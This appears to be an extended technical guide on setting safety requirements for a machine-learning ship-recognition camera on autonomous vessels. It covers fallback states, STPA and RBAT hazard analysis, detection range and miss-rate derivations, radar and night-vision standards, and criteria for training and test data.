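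If the network needs ten pixels to recognise a ship, it will not recognise an oncoming vessel 30 metres wide until the two ships are less than 1.2 miles apart. At 14 and 21 knots, they would cover that distance in two minutes. A buyer could not learn this from the data sheet. The ConOps also has to address the field of view, since a ship approaching from more than 61 degrees off the bow is outside the image.

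### From a bank of fog to a contingency plan

A module can leave its ODD without putting the ship in danger, and the MASS Code has separate terms for the two situations. The operational envelope (OE) describes the conditions in which the ship as a whole can operate safely. It includes the ODDs of all the relevant systems, the area, the traffic, the weather and the division of work between people and machines. If conditions worsen, a ship could go from normal operation to a contingency plan within an afternoon.

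1. **Normal operation.** The weather is clear and every system is within its ODD.
2. **Degraded state.** Fog cuts visibility to one mile. The camera is now outside its ODD, so the recognition module stops and reports that it is unavailable. The ConOps allows the ship to continue on radar and AIS at 8 knots, so the ship is still within its OE.
3. **Fallback state.** A fault in a shared network switch disables both radars. AIS shows only ships that transmit, and the ConOps does not allow the ship to sail on AIS alone. The ship has left its OE and enters a predefined safer condition. It alerts the operators, slows to 4 knots, and follows a planned track out of the traffic while an operator warns nearby ships by radio.
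4. **Contingency plan.** The engine fails and the ship can no longer hold that track. The operators call a tug, inform the coastal authority and anchor if the depth allows.

If the radars start working again during the fallback, the ship can return to its OE and resume the voyage. Under the Code, a ship is in an "unsafe state" if it has left its OE because of a fault or an exceeded capability but has not entered a fallback state. The invented ship would be in an unsafe state if it kept going at 8 knots because no system had detected the loss of the radars.

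The designer sets many of these boundaries. If each radar had its own connection, the faulty switch would have caused only another degraded state. But duplicate equipment does not help when a single cause disables both copies, which is why the risk assessment under the Code should consider events that affect several systems at once. Depending on the result, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

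### Why stopping may be the wrong fallback

Stopping as a fallback for a faulty sensor can make matters worse for a ship in a traffic lane, although a car is usually safer stopped at the roadside than driving on. A ship following three nautical miles behind at 15 knots would reach the stopped ship in 12 minutes. In fog, its crew may not realise in time that the ship ahead has stopped.

A stopped ship loses most of its ability to get out of the way, because a rudder needs water flowing past it. The ship then drifts with the wind and current. At two knots, it would reach shallow water one nautical mile away in half an hour. Anchoring would stop the drift but make the ship a fixed obstacle, and Rule 10 of the COLREG requires ships to avoid anchoring in a traffic separation scheme as far as practicable.

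Under the Code, a fallback state should prevent the ship's condition from deteriorating further without increasing the threat to people, other ships, infrastructure or the sea, and it should not create an intolerable risk of its own. The Code does not prescribe stopping. In a traffic lane, the fallback may be to slow down, keep enough speed to steer, and leave at the next exit. In a quiet bay, stopping may be right. The record attached to the ship's certificate has space for several fallback states, the conditions for entering each, and the order in which the ship tries them. An assessor should ask to see a separate fallback for each phase of the voyage and be suspicious of a design that has only one.

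### Finding hazards when nothing has broken

Many older methods of hazard analysis start with a broken part, such as a seized pump or a snapped cable, and trace the consequences. But a recognition module can overlook a fishing boat even when no part has broken, the lens is clean and the parameters are the ones that the authority approved. Kvinnesland and colleagues warn that an output can arrive on time and within the expected range and still be wrong. They call a failure "unannunciated" if the system gives the operators no cue, or a misleading one.

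System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from how a system is controlled, on the premise that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when no component has failed (*STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship*, 2025). The analyst defines the losses and hazards, diagrams who or what controls what, lists the control actions that would be unsafe, and works out how each could occur.

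For the invented ship, the loss to prevent is the death of a fishing crew. The hazard can be defined as it is in *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA*, a study of software for autonomous ships. In that definition, another vessel enters the ship's safety domain, the area of water around the ship that should stay clear. In the control diagram, remote operators supervise the navigation system, which commands the engine and rudder, and the radar, AIS and camera send information back. The control action considered here is a turn away from the fishing boat.

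| How the turn can be unsafe | What the ship does | How this can happen with every part working |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Holds its course towards the boat | The module learned to report only cargo ships, and the route planner treats an empty list as free water |
| Given when it does harm | Avoids a cargo ship by turning towards the boat | The camera reports the cargo ship alone |
| Given too late | Turns when the boat is already close | The module takes the boat for a cargo ship, but only once it spans 10 pixels, about 100 seconds before impact at 14 knots |
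| Ended too soon | Returns to its old course before the boat is clear | A wave hides the boat for a few seconds and the planner deletes it |

The recognition module's data sheet covers only cargo ships, so the module still meets its specification when it fails to report something else and the ship holds its course. The error is that the planner treats an empty list of detections as an empty sea. The list is also empty when the sea contains something the module never learned to report, or when the module has shut down in fog.

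The analysis therefore produces requirements for parts of the ship that contain no machine learning. The data stream needs a status message to distinguish "no ships" from "not working". The planner must not treat water as clear on camera data alone, and must keep a lost target in memory for a set time. The owner must show that the radar detects such boats in the expected waves, or keep the ship away from fishing grounds. Each row of the table can also become a test. Dugan, Skjetne and colleagues use the method this way in *Integration Test Procedures for a Collision Avoidance Decision Support System Using STPA*.

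A list of faulty components could easily have left all this out. The first hazard listed in Banda and Kannos (2019) is an object-detection sensor error, and the second is an AI software failure. The missed boat fits neither heading well, since the sensor and the software both worked as their maker said they would.

*STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* repeats Nancy Leveson's claim that STPA finds every accident scenario the older methods find, and more, with less work. The claim warrants caution because Leveson introduced the method. The result also depends on the control diagram, which several early analyses of autonomous ships left out for lack of technical detail, according to the same study. For the fishing boat, the diagram draws attention to the planner. A manufacturer can keep its network secret and still take part in STPA, but it has to disclose what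 each output means, including an empty one.

### What RBAT adds

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) from DNV to help national administrations analyse preliminary designs for autonomous ships. The MASS Code refers to both STPA and RBAT in its chapter on risk assessment. RBAT's eight prompts for finding unsafe conditions closely resemble the left-hand column of the table above. Pairing them with six types of cause gives 48 combinations for every function, though the analyst can set aside those that duplicate others or have no effect on safety.

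RBAT's main addition is a way to rank the results. Kvinnesland and colleagues consider the probability of a systematic failure, such as a gap in what a detector has learned, too difficult to determine. The standard method therefore leaves it out and derives the risk level from three other factors:

- **Severity** is the worst credible outcome if nothing intervenes. For the fishing boat, this is a collision that kills its crew.
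- **Exposure** is how often the ship meets the condition that makes the accident possible. It is low below 1% of the operating time in a voyage phase, medium from 1% to 10%, and high above that. If the ship spends 90 minutes of a 20-hour coastal passage among fishing boats, exposure is medium. At three hours it is high.
- **Mitigation** is whatever could still prevent the accident, and it must be independent of the function that failed.

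The independence rule affects remote supervision. RBAT distinguishes an active supervisor, who watches continuously, from a passive one, who responds when the system raises an alert. If the system fails to detect a boat, it raises no alert, so a passive supervisor offers no protection, however well trained. An owner who relies on a supervisor to catch missed boats therefore has to pay for continuous watching. The ready-made list of conditions includes sailing boats, jet skis and floating fishing equipment, but has no separate entry for working fishing boats, so the analyst has to add one.

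Leaving out the probability is honest, but it means that a detector that misses one boat in ten can get the same risk level as one that misses one in a thousand, unless the manufacturer uses an optional step that gives credit for a well-argued low failure rate. RBAT can show that the camera's accuracy matters in fishing grounds without showing how accurate it must be. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) turns a safety target for the whole vehicle into a numerical target for the learned component. It does this by combining a search for hazards with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes with a probability at each branch. Its case studies include simulated underwater vehicles. An applicant could sensibly use STPA or RBAT to find the dangerous misses and a fault tree to limit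 how often they happen, provided that the probabilities in the tree come from evidence.

### When the system does not notice that it has left its domain

Under the MASS Code, a system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its ODD. Koch and colleagues go further and want a module to give no output outside its ODD, which the authority would test by feeding in unsuitable data. However, a detector may be least able to recognise the conditions it handles worst. For example, a network that has not learned to recognise spray on the lens may report an empty sea with high confidence. The system would then not enter its degraded state or start its fallback or contingency plan, because each depends on the problem being detected.

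This problem is more serious for some conditions than for others. A motion sensor can measure roll and pitch, and the height of the sun can be calculated from the time and a GNSS position. But the data sheet lists the video feed as the sensor's only input, so the product as described would have to estimate these conditions from its own images. Connecting it to other instruments would be a cheap improvement. Visibility is harder to measure, since a meter on the mast measures the air around the ship and not a fog bank two miles ahead. No extra instrument would solve the problem for the type of target, because the module would have to detect a fishing boat before it could report that the boat lies outside its domain.

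Methods for recognising unfamiliar images can narrow the gap, but they also make errors. A more dependable solution is to stop excluding conditions that cannot be measured. If the ship will meet fishing boats, either the ODD should include them and the test should count them, or another sensor must detect them without the camera. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) uses STPA to analyse malfunctions and a separate method from the car industry, SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), to analyse use in the wrong environment.

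Even a measurable limit can be hard to apply. A ship in a moderate swell may roll past 5 degrees and back every few seconds, and a module that applied the data sheet's limit strictly would switch off and on with every wave. The ODD needs a rule for this, for example that the module shuts down after three such rolls in a minute and restarts after ten minutes without one. For each row of the table, an approving body should ask which instrument detects that the ship has crossed the limit, how quickly it does so, and what the ship does in the meantime. If no instrument can detect it, the hazard analysis should assume that the ship will cross the limit unnoticed.

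### What module boundaries hide and reveal

Dividing the sensor into a recognition module and a bearing module shows whether a wrong bearing comes from poor recognition or poor geometry, but it can also conceal errors that arise between the two. For example, when a 200-metre ship lies side-on one mile ahead, the recognition module might draw its box around only the stern third. A test that only counts the ships found would score this as a success. The bearing module would then correctly calculate the bearing of a point about two degrees from the middle of the ship. If the next box covers the whole hull, the reported bearing jumps by two degrees although the true bearing has not changed. Software that looks for a steady bearing, as Rule 7 of the COLREG requires, could conclude that there is no risk of collision.

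Other errors arise outside both modules. The sensor measures bearings from the ship's own bow, while Rule 7 concerns compass bearings, so another component must add the ship's heading. If the ship is turning at 30 degrees a minute and the heading arrives two seconds late, every bearing is one degree off. Neither module's test would detect this error, or an error in the software that matches each ship's box in one image to its box in the next.

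A wider boundary has the opposite weakness. In one example, Kvinnesland and colleagues treat AIS, radar, lidar, cameras and several other instruments as a single situation awareness system. A test at that level shows whether the ship notices the fishing boat, which is what the fishing crew would care about. But in a calm-water test the radar may find every boat, so the system passes even if the camera contributes nothing. The camera's failure then appears only when waves hide the boat from the radar. The boundary's width also changes the assessed risk, because in RBAT a broadly defined function takes on the risk level of its most critical part.

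Koch and colleagues mention testing the two modules together to save time, but the jumping bearing is a better reason to do so. The authority should test each module alone to locate faults, then test both together on the same image sequences, with the heading data connected and the ship turning.

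## Setting the accuracy the system must reach

Koch and colleagues illustrate an audit with a hypothetical camera whose data sheet lists a 95% recognition rate for ships. They do not derive that figure from what a ship has to do. An applicant must derive its own figure, because an Administration cannot tell from a round number whether it is high enough. The derivation can start from the time a ship needs to avoid a collision, which determines how far away the system must detect the other vessel. The harm from a missed vessel then determines how often the system may miss one.

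### How far away the system must detect a ship

Suppose two cargo ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, closing at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. One of them needs ten minutes to track the other, decide and turn, and its master wants to pass at least one mile clear. The distance between them shrinks by five miles in those ten minutes, so the system must detect the other ship at six miles.

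The ten minutes are an assumption, and the applicant should show what they consist of. Three minutes for tracking is reasonable, because IMO's 2004 radar standard allows a radar that long to predict a target's motion. The decision might take two minutes, including the time a remote operator needs to take over if the design relies on one. The ship might then need a minute to respond to the rudder, which leaves four minutes on the new course.

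How closely the ships pass depends heavily on the six miles. The ship takes six minutes to track, decide and begin to answer the rudder, and in that time the gap shrinks by three miles. If the ship then turns instantly and the other holds its course, the closest distance between them is the remaining gap multiplied by the sine of half the turn angle.

| Detected at | Gap when the ship turns | Turn needed to pass one mile clear |
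|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 3 miles | 39° |
| 5 miles | 2 miles | 60° |
| 4.5 miles | 1.5 miles | 84° |
| 4 miles | 1 mile | 180°, a complete reversal of course |

Detection at six miles allows an ordinary avoiding turn, large enough for the other ship to notice. Detection at four miles is too late for the ships to pass one mile apart, although they are still eight minutes from colliding.

The required range depends on the closing speed. A ferry at 35 knots meeting a cargo ship at 15 would need more than nine miles on the same assumptions. The range can be shorter for a fishing boat. If the invented coastal ship makes 14 knots and the boat comes towards it at 4, they close at 0.3 miles a minute. To allow ten minutes and a passing distance of half a mile, the system must detect the boat at 3.5 miles. A requirement that gives one range for all vessels therefore implicitly assumes a speed, which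 the applicant should state.

### Whether the camera can see that far

The lens in the data sheet covers 122 degrees, which leaves few pixels per degree. With a more favourable 60-degree lens and the same 2,592 pixels across, a 10-metre boat lying side-on would span six or seven pixels at two miles, depending on the lens design, and fewer than four at 3.5 miles. An oncoming cargo ship 30 metres wide would span as many pixels at six miles as the boat does at two.

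If the network needs ten pixels to recognise a vessel, as in the illustrative operating limits for this camera, it will detect the oncoming ship at four miles at most and the boat at little more than one mile. The camera alone therefore fails both requirements, even with the better lens.

Ten pixels is only an assumption. *Electronic Outlook* (Blanke, Hansen and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Danish Maritime Authority, tested a neural network on pictures from ferries and found that it detected objects satisfactorily only when they covered more than 400 to 500 pixels in area. With the 60-degree lens, a boat 10 metres long and 3 metres high covers that area only within about a third of a mile, which leaves roughly a minute. The threshold comes from one 2018 network with a small training set, and better networks can detect objects that cover fewer pixels. The same report cites a method specialised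 in tiny objects that detected an inflatable boat at five pixels. The applicant has to measure the threshold for its own network before promising a detection range.

With a longer lens, a camera could give the boat ten pixels at 3.5 miles, but it would cover only about 23 degrees. The ship would need six such cameras to watch the 122 degrees on the data sheet.

The cheaper solution is to set the range requirement for the lookout as a whole and divide it among the sensors. Radar can detect cargo ships at the required six miles. IMO requires an X-band radar to detect the small boat at 3.4 miles in clear conditions, which is almost the range needed. If waves hide the boat from the radar, the ship has to rely on the camera, which reaches only about a mile. The concept of operations must allow for this shorter range with a lower speed, a faster reaction or a route away from the fishing grounds.

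### What to count

After fixing the range, the applicant has to decide what counts as one success or failure. The camera takes 15 images a second, so a ship in view for ten minutes appears in 9,000 of them. If 20 ships pass and the software finds them in 95% of the images, it may have missed each ship in one image out of 20, which hardly matters because the next image follows in a fifteenth of a second. The same 95% could also mean that it found 19 ships in every image and never found the twentieth.

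| Unit | What counts as a success | What the figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The right answer for one picture | A ship missed in every picture |
| Object | A box around one labelled ship in one picture | The same, though it separates several ships in a picture |
| Track | An unbroken record of one ship under one identity | A record that starts too late |
| Encounter | A report in time to act, kept up until the ship is past | Why a failure happened |

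Collision avoidance needs at least a track, because a single picture does not show where a ship is going. *NavEYE* (2026) describes a system that combines cameras with radar and AIS and rates risk by predicting how close the other ship will come and how soon. Both predictions require a series of positions. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), people who tried a camera-based warning display asked for continuous tracking so that hazards would not "disappear" between frames. Without it, they found it harder to check whether a suggested manoeuvre would keep them clear.

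Even for single objects, the usual scores work poorly for ships. Computer-vision researchers normally accept a detection if the software's box overlaps the labelled box enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A distant ship might be six pixels wide and three high. If the software draws a box of the right size but one pixel too low, the score drops to 50%, although the bearing is exactly right. *Are object detection assessment criteria ready for maritime computer vision?* (2018) finds overlap scores unsuitable at sea and proposes measures based on the bottom edge of the box.

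In *Outlook for Navigation*, a conference paper on the Danish trials, Blanke, Hansen and colleagues (2019) make a similar objection to mean average precision, a standard summary score built on such overlaps. The score gives no special weight to the objects that endanger the ship. Their network scored a seemingly poor 62.7%, yet it found every nearby ship and buoy in the validation images.

The encounter is the best unit for acceptance because each missed encounter could lead to a collision. However, encounters take weeks at sea to collect, while a test laboratory can run thousands of images in an afternoon. Image and object scores are still useful for finding faults and comparing versions, but an applicant who offers only those has to show how they translate into performance on encounters.

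### Ninety-five per cent of ships, five per cent of what?

In the audit that Koch and colleagues propose, the camera passes if it identifies at least 95% of the ships in the test data and reports no more than 5% of the non-ships as ships. Both limits must hold for all test data within the operational design domain. Their study's made-up results, with 99.6% of ships identified and under 0.4% false positives, pass easily.

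The second limit depends on what counts as a non-ship. The data sheet refers to non-ship objects, which could mean objects such as buoys and rocks. If the camera passes 20 buoys in an hour and mistakes 5% of them for ships, the crew gets one false report an hour. But the tester may count every empty image as a non-ship. The camera takes 900 images a minute, so the same 5% limit would then permit up to 45 false reports a minute before any filtering.

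Stating the requirement in false alarms per hour avoids this ambiguity, and the applicant can derive the limit from the officer's workload and the share of reports that would be false. If checking an alarm takes 20 seconds and the officer can spare 1% of the watch, or 36 seconds an hour, the workload allows nearly two false alarms an hour. But a ship that meets 40 others in a day receives fewer than two genuine reports an hour, so more than half of all reports would be false and the officer would soon stop checking them. One false alarm per four-hour watch would reduce the false share to about one in eight. If the software steers the ship, a false alarm causes an unnecessary turn, possibly towards another vessel, so the limit has to come from the hazard analysis instead.

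The applicant must set the limits for false alarms and misses together, because the manufacturer can reduce either one by moving the confidence threshold, which increases the other. Researchers often compare false-positive rates at a fixed detection rate. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, use the false-positive rate at 95% detection to test how well software separates familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. They warn that some researchers count the familiar objects as the positives and others count the unfamiliar ones, without stating which. An applicant who quotes such a figure should state what the software was supposed to find and what counted as a mistake.

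### Why errors come in runs

Manufacturers usually filter out single-image errors by waiting for several detections in close succession. Suppose the software reports a ship only after finding it in eight of ten successive images. If each image without a ship had an independent 5% chance of a false detection, the filter would let through fewer than one false alarm per year of continuous running.

The images are not independent, because whatever caused an error in one is usually still there in the next. Blanke and colleagues found that most of their false detections were distant land or clouds mistaken for ships, and some were parts of the ferry itself. A cloud that looks like a sail for ten minutes produces 9,000 similar images and passes any filter that lasts less than ten minutes. The ferry's structure is always in view, but it is easy to mask because it stays in the same place in the image.

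Misses behave the same way. If each image had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of missing a boat in ten successive images would be about one in ten trillion. But a network that has never learned to recognise a low grey hull against a grey sea may miss the boat in all ten images and in the next thousand.

The radar standard also uses an eight-in-ten rule, but ten radar scans provide stronger evidence than ten camera images. A radar antenna typically takes two or three seconds to turn once, so ten scans take around 25 seconds, during which the waves move and the echoes change. The camera takes ten images in two-thirds of a second. If its errors typically last 30 seconds, an hour of video contains about 120 separate trials rather than 54,000, so a test can also prove less. The requirement should therefore limit the number of false alarms the crew would hear after filtering, counting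 each long-lasting mistake once. The applicant should separately state how long a mistake usually lasts.

### Equipment standards as a source of numbers

IMO's radar standard is an example of a finished requirement. It gives minimum detection ranges, in nautical miles, for named targets in clear conditions.

| Target | Height above the sea | X-band | S-band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreline | 60 m | 20 | 20 |
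| Shoreline | 6 m | 8 | 8 |
| Shoreline | 3 m | 6 | 6 |
| Ship over 5,000 gross tonnage | 10 m | 11 | 11 |
| Ship over 500 gross tonnage | 5 m | 8 | 8 |
| Small vessel with a radar reflector | 4 m | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Buoy with a corner reflector | 3.5 m | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Typical navigation buoy | 3.5 m | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 10-metre vessel without a reflector | 2 m | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Typical channel marker | 1 m | 2.0 | 1.0 |

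The standard also limits measurement errors. Bearings must be accurate to within 1°. After three minutes of steady tracking, the predicted distance of closest approach must be accurate to within 0.3 miles and the predicted time to within half a minute, each with 95% probability. Detection must keep working while the ship rolls or pitches by 10°, whereas the hypothetical camera's limits are 5° of roll and 3° of pitch.

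Such figures are useful because governments have already accepted them and laboratories can test against them. Koch and colleagues would let manufacturers set criteria at least as strict as an existing standard, and they want authorities to agree on international norms for AI components.

A weakness of these figures is that they reflect the technology as well as the task. IMO's *Performance Standards for Navigational Radar Equipment* (1971) required radar to detect a 5,000-ton ship at 7 miles and a 10-metre vessel at 3 miles. By 2004 the required range had risen to 11 miles for the large ship but only to 3.4 miles at X-band for the small vessel. Small boats need to be detected as much as large ships do, so the difference probably has more to do with what radar can do. The 2004 standards base performance on both user requirements and up-to-date technology, so the 3.4-mile requirement does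 not prove that 3.4 miles is enough.

The closest precedent for a camera is IMO's *Performance standards for night vision equipment for high-speed craft*, which applies to equipment installed since July 2002. The equipment must detect a black metal target at 600 metres with at least 90% probability, under starlight without a moon. The part of the target above the water measures 1.5 by 0.5 metres. The International Organization for Standardization publishes the matching test methods as ISO 16273 (ISO, 2020). A craft at 35 knots covers 600 metres in 33 seconds, which may be enough time for a nimble ferry but not for a 200-metre cargo ship.

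The night-vision standard is a useful model because it fixes the target, the light, the distance and the probability together. But it would transfer poorly to a learned detector. The black target stands in for logs, oil drums, small boats and whales, which is sensible when a person looks at the screen and recognises the objects. A manufacturer could train a network on pictures of the target itself, and the network would then pass the test but might still overlook a log. A standard for learned detectors would have to describe a population of targets and keep the test pictures secret.

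### Measuring the human lookout

The MASS Code's comparison with a conventional ship suggests that the required accuracy could also be based on the performance of the person the software assists or replaces. The Danish trials are a rare attempt to measure that performance on working ships. Navigators on three ferries wore glasses that recorded where they looked, while cameras filmed the water ahead. Blanke and colleagues compared when the software first classified an object with when the navigator's eyes first rested on it for at least a tenth of a second.

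The software detected objects an average of 24 seconds before the navigator did, with a lead of 30 seconds for ships and 11 for buoys. The standard deviation of the differences was 41 seconds. If they followed the bell curve that the study fits to them, the navigator was first for about 28% of the objects. Software that is earlier on average can therefore still be later in many cases, and those cases are the ones that matter if it replaces the lookout.

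A navigator may also be aware of a ship before looking directly at it. They may already know of it from the radar, or see it from the corner of an eye and leave it for later because it is no threat. Some of the 24 seconds may therefore reflect good prioritising rather than slowness to notice. The glasses could not show which object on the radar or chart screen the navigator was looking at, and they worked only in daylight.

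The timing leaves out the navigator's anticipation of ships that are not yet visible. In one example from the study, the ferry *Pernille* crosses a traffic lane near Kronborg Castle, where a headland hides approaching ships from both the navigator and the radar. The navigator knows that large, fast ships may emerge, and watches the headland and the AIS before any ship is visible. Even a camera that reacted as soon as a bow came round the headland would react after the navigator had started watching for it.

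In the validation images, the network found all 47 nearby buoys and all 83 nearby ships, but only 27 of 82 distant buoys. For distant ships, the paper's table shows all 51 found, but its text gives about 66%. The network also reported 40 objects that were not there, about one in six of its reports. Blanke and colleagues point out that distant objects come closer and the network eventually finds them. This defence is fair if enough time remains. Most of the objects in the trials passed out of view within 200 seconds of detection. Blanke and colleagues consider that time adequate for these ferries, but the cargo ship in the range calculation needs three times as long.

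The study's main limitation is that it gives no miss rate for the navigators, which is the number an applicant most needs. A better experiment would ask lookouts to call out each vessel as they see it, by day and by night, and compare their calls with a complete record from radar and video. It should include tired lookouts at four in the morning, because a conventional ship's real performance includes theirs. An Administration should then decide openly whether to set the standard by the average lookout or a good one.

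The human standard can also come from the rules instead of from measurement. *Proposal of Performance Indicators for Situational Awareness Systems* (Umeda and Shimizu, 2024) starts from the STCW Convention on training and watchkeeping. Rahikainen and Valdez Banda break down the lookout's task into functions and draw requirements from statutory documents and class guidelines. This helps to avoid missing parts of the lookout's job, such as listening for fog signals. But the rules describe a proper lookout in words, so someone still has to set the required percentages.

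### Working back from a tolerable risk

A risk target for the whole ship can supply a percentage directly. One principle that Dong and colleagues suggest for setting the target is "globally at least equivalent", meaning that the new system as a whole must be no more dangerous than the human or conventional system it replaces. For a missed vessel the calculation needs only one line:

*Collisions per year = encounters per year × miss rate × chance that the other safeguards fail × chance of contact if nobody acts*

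The invented coastal ship has no crew, and every input here is an assumption made for illustration. Each year the ship has 500 encounters with fishing boats that would pass within half a mile if neither vessel acted. The radar also fails to find the boat in one case out of 100. The calculation assumes that the boat's crew do nothing to avoid a collision, since they may be busy with their nets. If the boats' paths are spread evenly over the one-mile-wide strip, a ship 30 metres wide hits a 10-metre boat about once in every 50 encounters in which neither vessel acts. The owner and the Administration agree to tolerate one such collision in 10,000 ship-years.

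Without the camera, the ship would have 500 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.1 collisions a year. To reduce this to 0.0001, the camera must miss no more than one encounter in 1,000. If the data sheet's 95% meant that the camera detected the boat in 95% of encounters with fishing boats, there would be one collision every 200 ship-years, or about one every ten years in a fleet of 20 such ships.

The limit differs by type of vessel, again on assumed inputs.

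| | Fishing boat | Cargo ship | Kayak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters a year | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Chance that radar and AIS also fail | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Certain |
| Chance of contact if nobody acts | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| Tolerable collisions a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Most encounters the camera may miss** | **1 in 1,000** | **1 in 500** | **1 in 10,000** |

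Cargo ships get the loosest limit because radar and AIS almost always show them, even though the tolerable rate of collisions with them is ten times lower. The hypothetical camera recognises only cargo ships, the vessels for which a camera is least needed.

The third input, the chance that the other safeguards fail, is the easiest to get wrong. It must be the chance that they fail *when the camera has missed the boat*. Suppose that the radar loses boats only in rough seas, which occur 5% of the time, and that it loses one in five boats in those conditions. Its average failure rate is then one in 100, as assumed. But if half of the camera's misses happen in rough seas, the radar fails in one out of ten of the cases where the camera has failed. The camera can then be allowed to miss only one encounter in 10,000, instead of one in 1,000.

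The other inputs are uncertain too. Many small boats carry no transmitter, so AIS records would undercount the encounters, and the owner may need a radar or camera survey. If each of the four inputs is wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the answer is wrong by a factor of 81. Demonstrating a miss rate of one in 1,000 also takes thousands of independent encounters. Dong and colleagues see no settled way yet to derive such requirements.

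Even so, the risk target is the best source for the miss rate, because it lets others challenge the assumptions and shows what else the owner could change. If the camera cannot do better than one miss in 100, the owner can look for the remaining tenfold reduction in risk elsewhere, for example by avoiding the fishing grounds on nine voyages out of ten. Equipment standards are the better source for measurement errors and for the form of the test. Once someone has measured human performance properly, it is most useful for checking that the whole lookout is no worse than the one it replaces.

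### Separate limits for range, labels, bearing and delay

The calculation above treats an encounter as either missed or not, but a late report is still partly useful. If the system reports the fishing boat at two miles instead of the required 3.5, five minutes remain, and if it reports the boat at one mile, less than two minutes remain. The applicant can therefore set several limits for the same boat. For example, the system might have to report 90% of boats by 3.5 miles, 99% by two miles and 99.9% by one mile. With this camera, the system would rely mainly on the radar to meet the first limit. The 99.9% figure can serve as the miss limit only if the ship can still avoid a boat at one mile, which the designer has to show.

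Wrong labels need their own limits, based on the harm they do. If the software mistakes a buoy for a ship, it may cause an unnecessary turn. Mistaking a ship for a buoy is more dangerous, because the route planner will treat the ship as stationary. Becktor and colleagues report 97.6% accuracy for a baseline network that sorted pictures into seven classes, including red and green buoys, commercial vessels, and sailing boats with the sail up or down. An overall figure like this combines harmless confusions with serious ones, so the requirement should name the serious ones and limit each separately.

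Bearings must be accurate enough for the lookout to notice whether another ship's bearing is changing, because a ship on a collision course keeps the same bearing. If a ship six miles away is going to pass one mile clear, at a closing speed of 30 knots, its bearing changes by only about 3° in the first three minutes and nearly 5° in the first four. An error of up to 1° in each measurement can make the measured change wrong by up to 2°. After three minutes, a passing ship could then show a change of as little as 1° and a colliding one as much as 2°, so the system could not reliably tell them apart. After four minutes it could, but only one of the two minutes allowed for the decision would be left. With errors of up to 2°, telling them apart would take about five and a half minutes, by which time the system's own ship should already be responding to the rudder. The largest workable error is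 therefore about 1°, the same limit as for radar, or about three-quarters of a degree if the system must decide after three minutes.

A constant bearing error does less harm than a fluctuating one. If the camera points half a degree too far to the left, every bearing is wrong by the same amount, so the ship appears in the wrong place on the chart but the change in its bearing is still right. If the detection box jumps from stern to bow between images, the change in bearing is wrong too. The applicant should set one limit for the constant part of the error and another for the fluctuation. At close range, a limit in degrees stops making sense, because a 200-metre vessel seen side-on from one mile away is 6° wide. The requirement there can be that the bearing falls on the hull.

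Koch and colleagues suggest checking the camera's bearings against AIS or radar, and assuming a sensible accuracy if the manufacturer has not specified one. A tester cannot use a radar that may be 1° wrong to prove that the camera is within 1°, and so needs a more accurate reference.

Delay takes two forms. The first is the time between the moment a vessel becomes recognisable and the moment the system reports it, including any filtering. At a closing speed of 30 knots, the vessel comes about 300 metres closer during a 20-second filter delay, which is acceptable at six miles but serious at half a mile. The second is the age of each bearing when it reaches the screen or the planner. On a ship turning at 30 degrees a minute, a bearing half a second old is a quarter of a degree off. If the camera's aim may also be wrong by half a degree, errors in the bounding box can add only another quarter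 of a degree before the total exceeds 1°.

The system has to meet all of these limits at once, with the same frozen model and settings. Otherwise a manufacturer could meet the miss-rate limit at a low confidence threshold, the false-alarm limit at a high one and the delay limit with the filter switched off. The approval basis should therefore record the threshold and filter settings next to the limits, and any change to those settings should count as a change to the system.

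## Collecting and checking the training and test data

A limit of one missed fishing boat in 1,000 means little until someone has stated which boats, in what light and in what sea. For the bearing sensor, the test pictures settle this. The maker needs one collection of pictures to train the network and another to test it, with the right answer attached to every picture. Both collections must cover the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). The work runs in this order:

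1. Turn the limits in the ODD into a list of conditions, and decide how many vessels to photograph in each.
2. Collect pictures with the camera, lens and mounting height that the product will use.
3. Label every vessel with a box and a type, and record the light, the waves and the range.
4. Check the labels, and compare what the collection contains with the list of conditions.
5. Split the pictures into training and test sets that share no voyages and no vessels.
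6. Document where the pictures came from and what they lack.

Checking usually reveals gaps, so the maker should expect to go out and collect again.

### Four criteria for the data

Under AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learning components, data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A detector trained on data that meet only three of these criteria can still be dangerous.

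| Criterion | Meaning | How a detector fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The pictures resemble what this camera will see on this ship | The maker trains on harbour surveillance pictures, which look down on ships against a quay. From the foremast, ships stand on the horizon against the sky, and the network misses some |
| Completeness | Every condition in the ODD appears for every type of target | The photographers went out only on calm days. In two-metre waves a fishing boat's hull keeps disappearing, and the network has never seen a wheelhouse on its own |
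| Accuracy | The labels are right | The labellers overlooked distant boats. Training then penalises the network for finding them |
| Balance | Each type of target has enough examples | There are 450 cargo ships for every kayak. The network can ignore all the kayaks and hardly lower its training score |

Balance in the data conflicts with relevance. AMLAS ideally calls for equal numbers of every type of object, but kayaks are rarer at sea than cargo ships. Koch and colleagues want the manufacturer to check that the mix of objects represents real use. Bureau Veritas' guidance note NI692, *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), also calls for training data that represent real conditions as far as possible. But a strictly representative collection would contain too few kayaks to train or test a model on.

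The training set needs enough examples of kayaks for the network to learn what they look like, however small their share of the traffic. The test set needs a minimum number of vessels in each condition. The tester can then weight the results by how often the ship meets each condition to get a realistic overall figure. AMLAS allows the final test data to over-represent difficult cases, as long as those cases are realistic.

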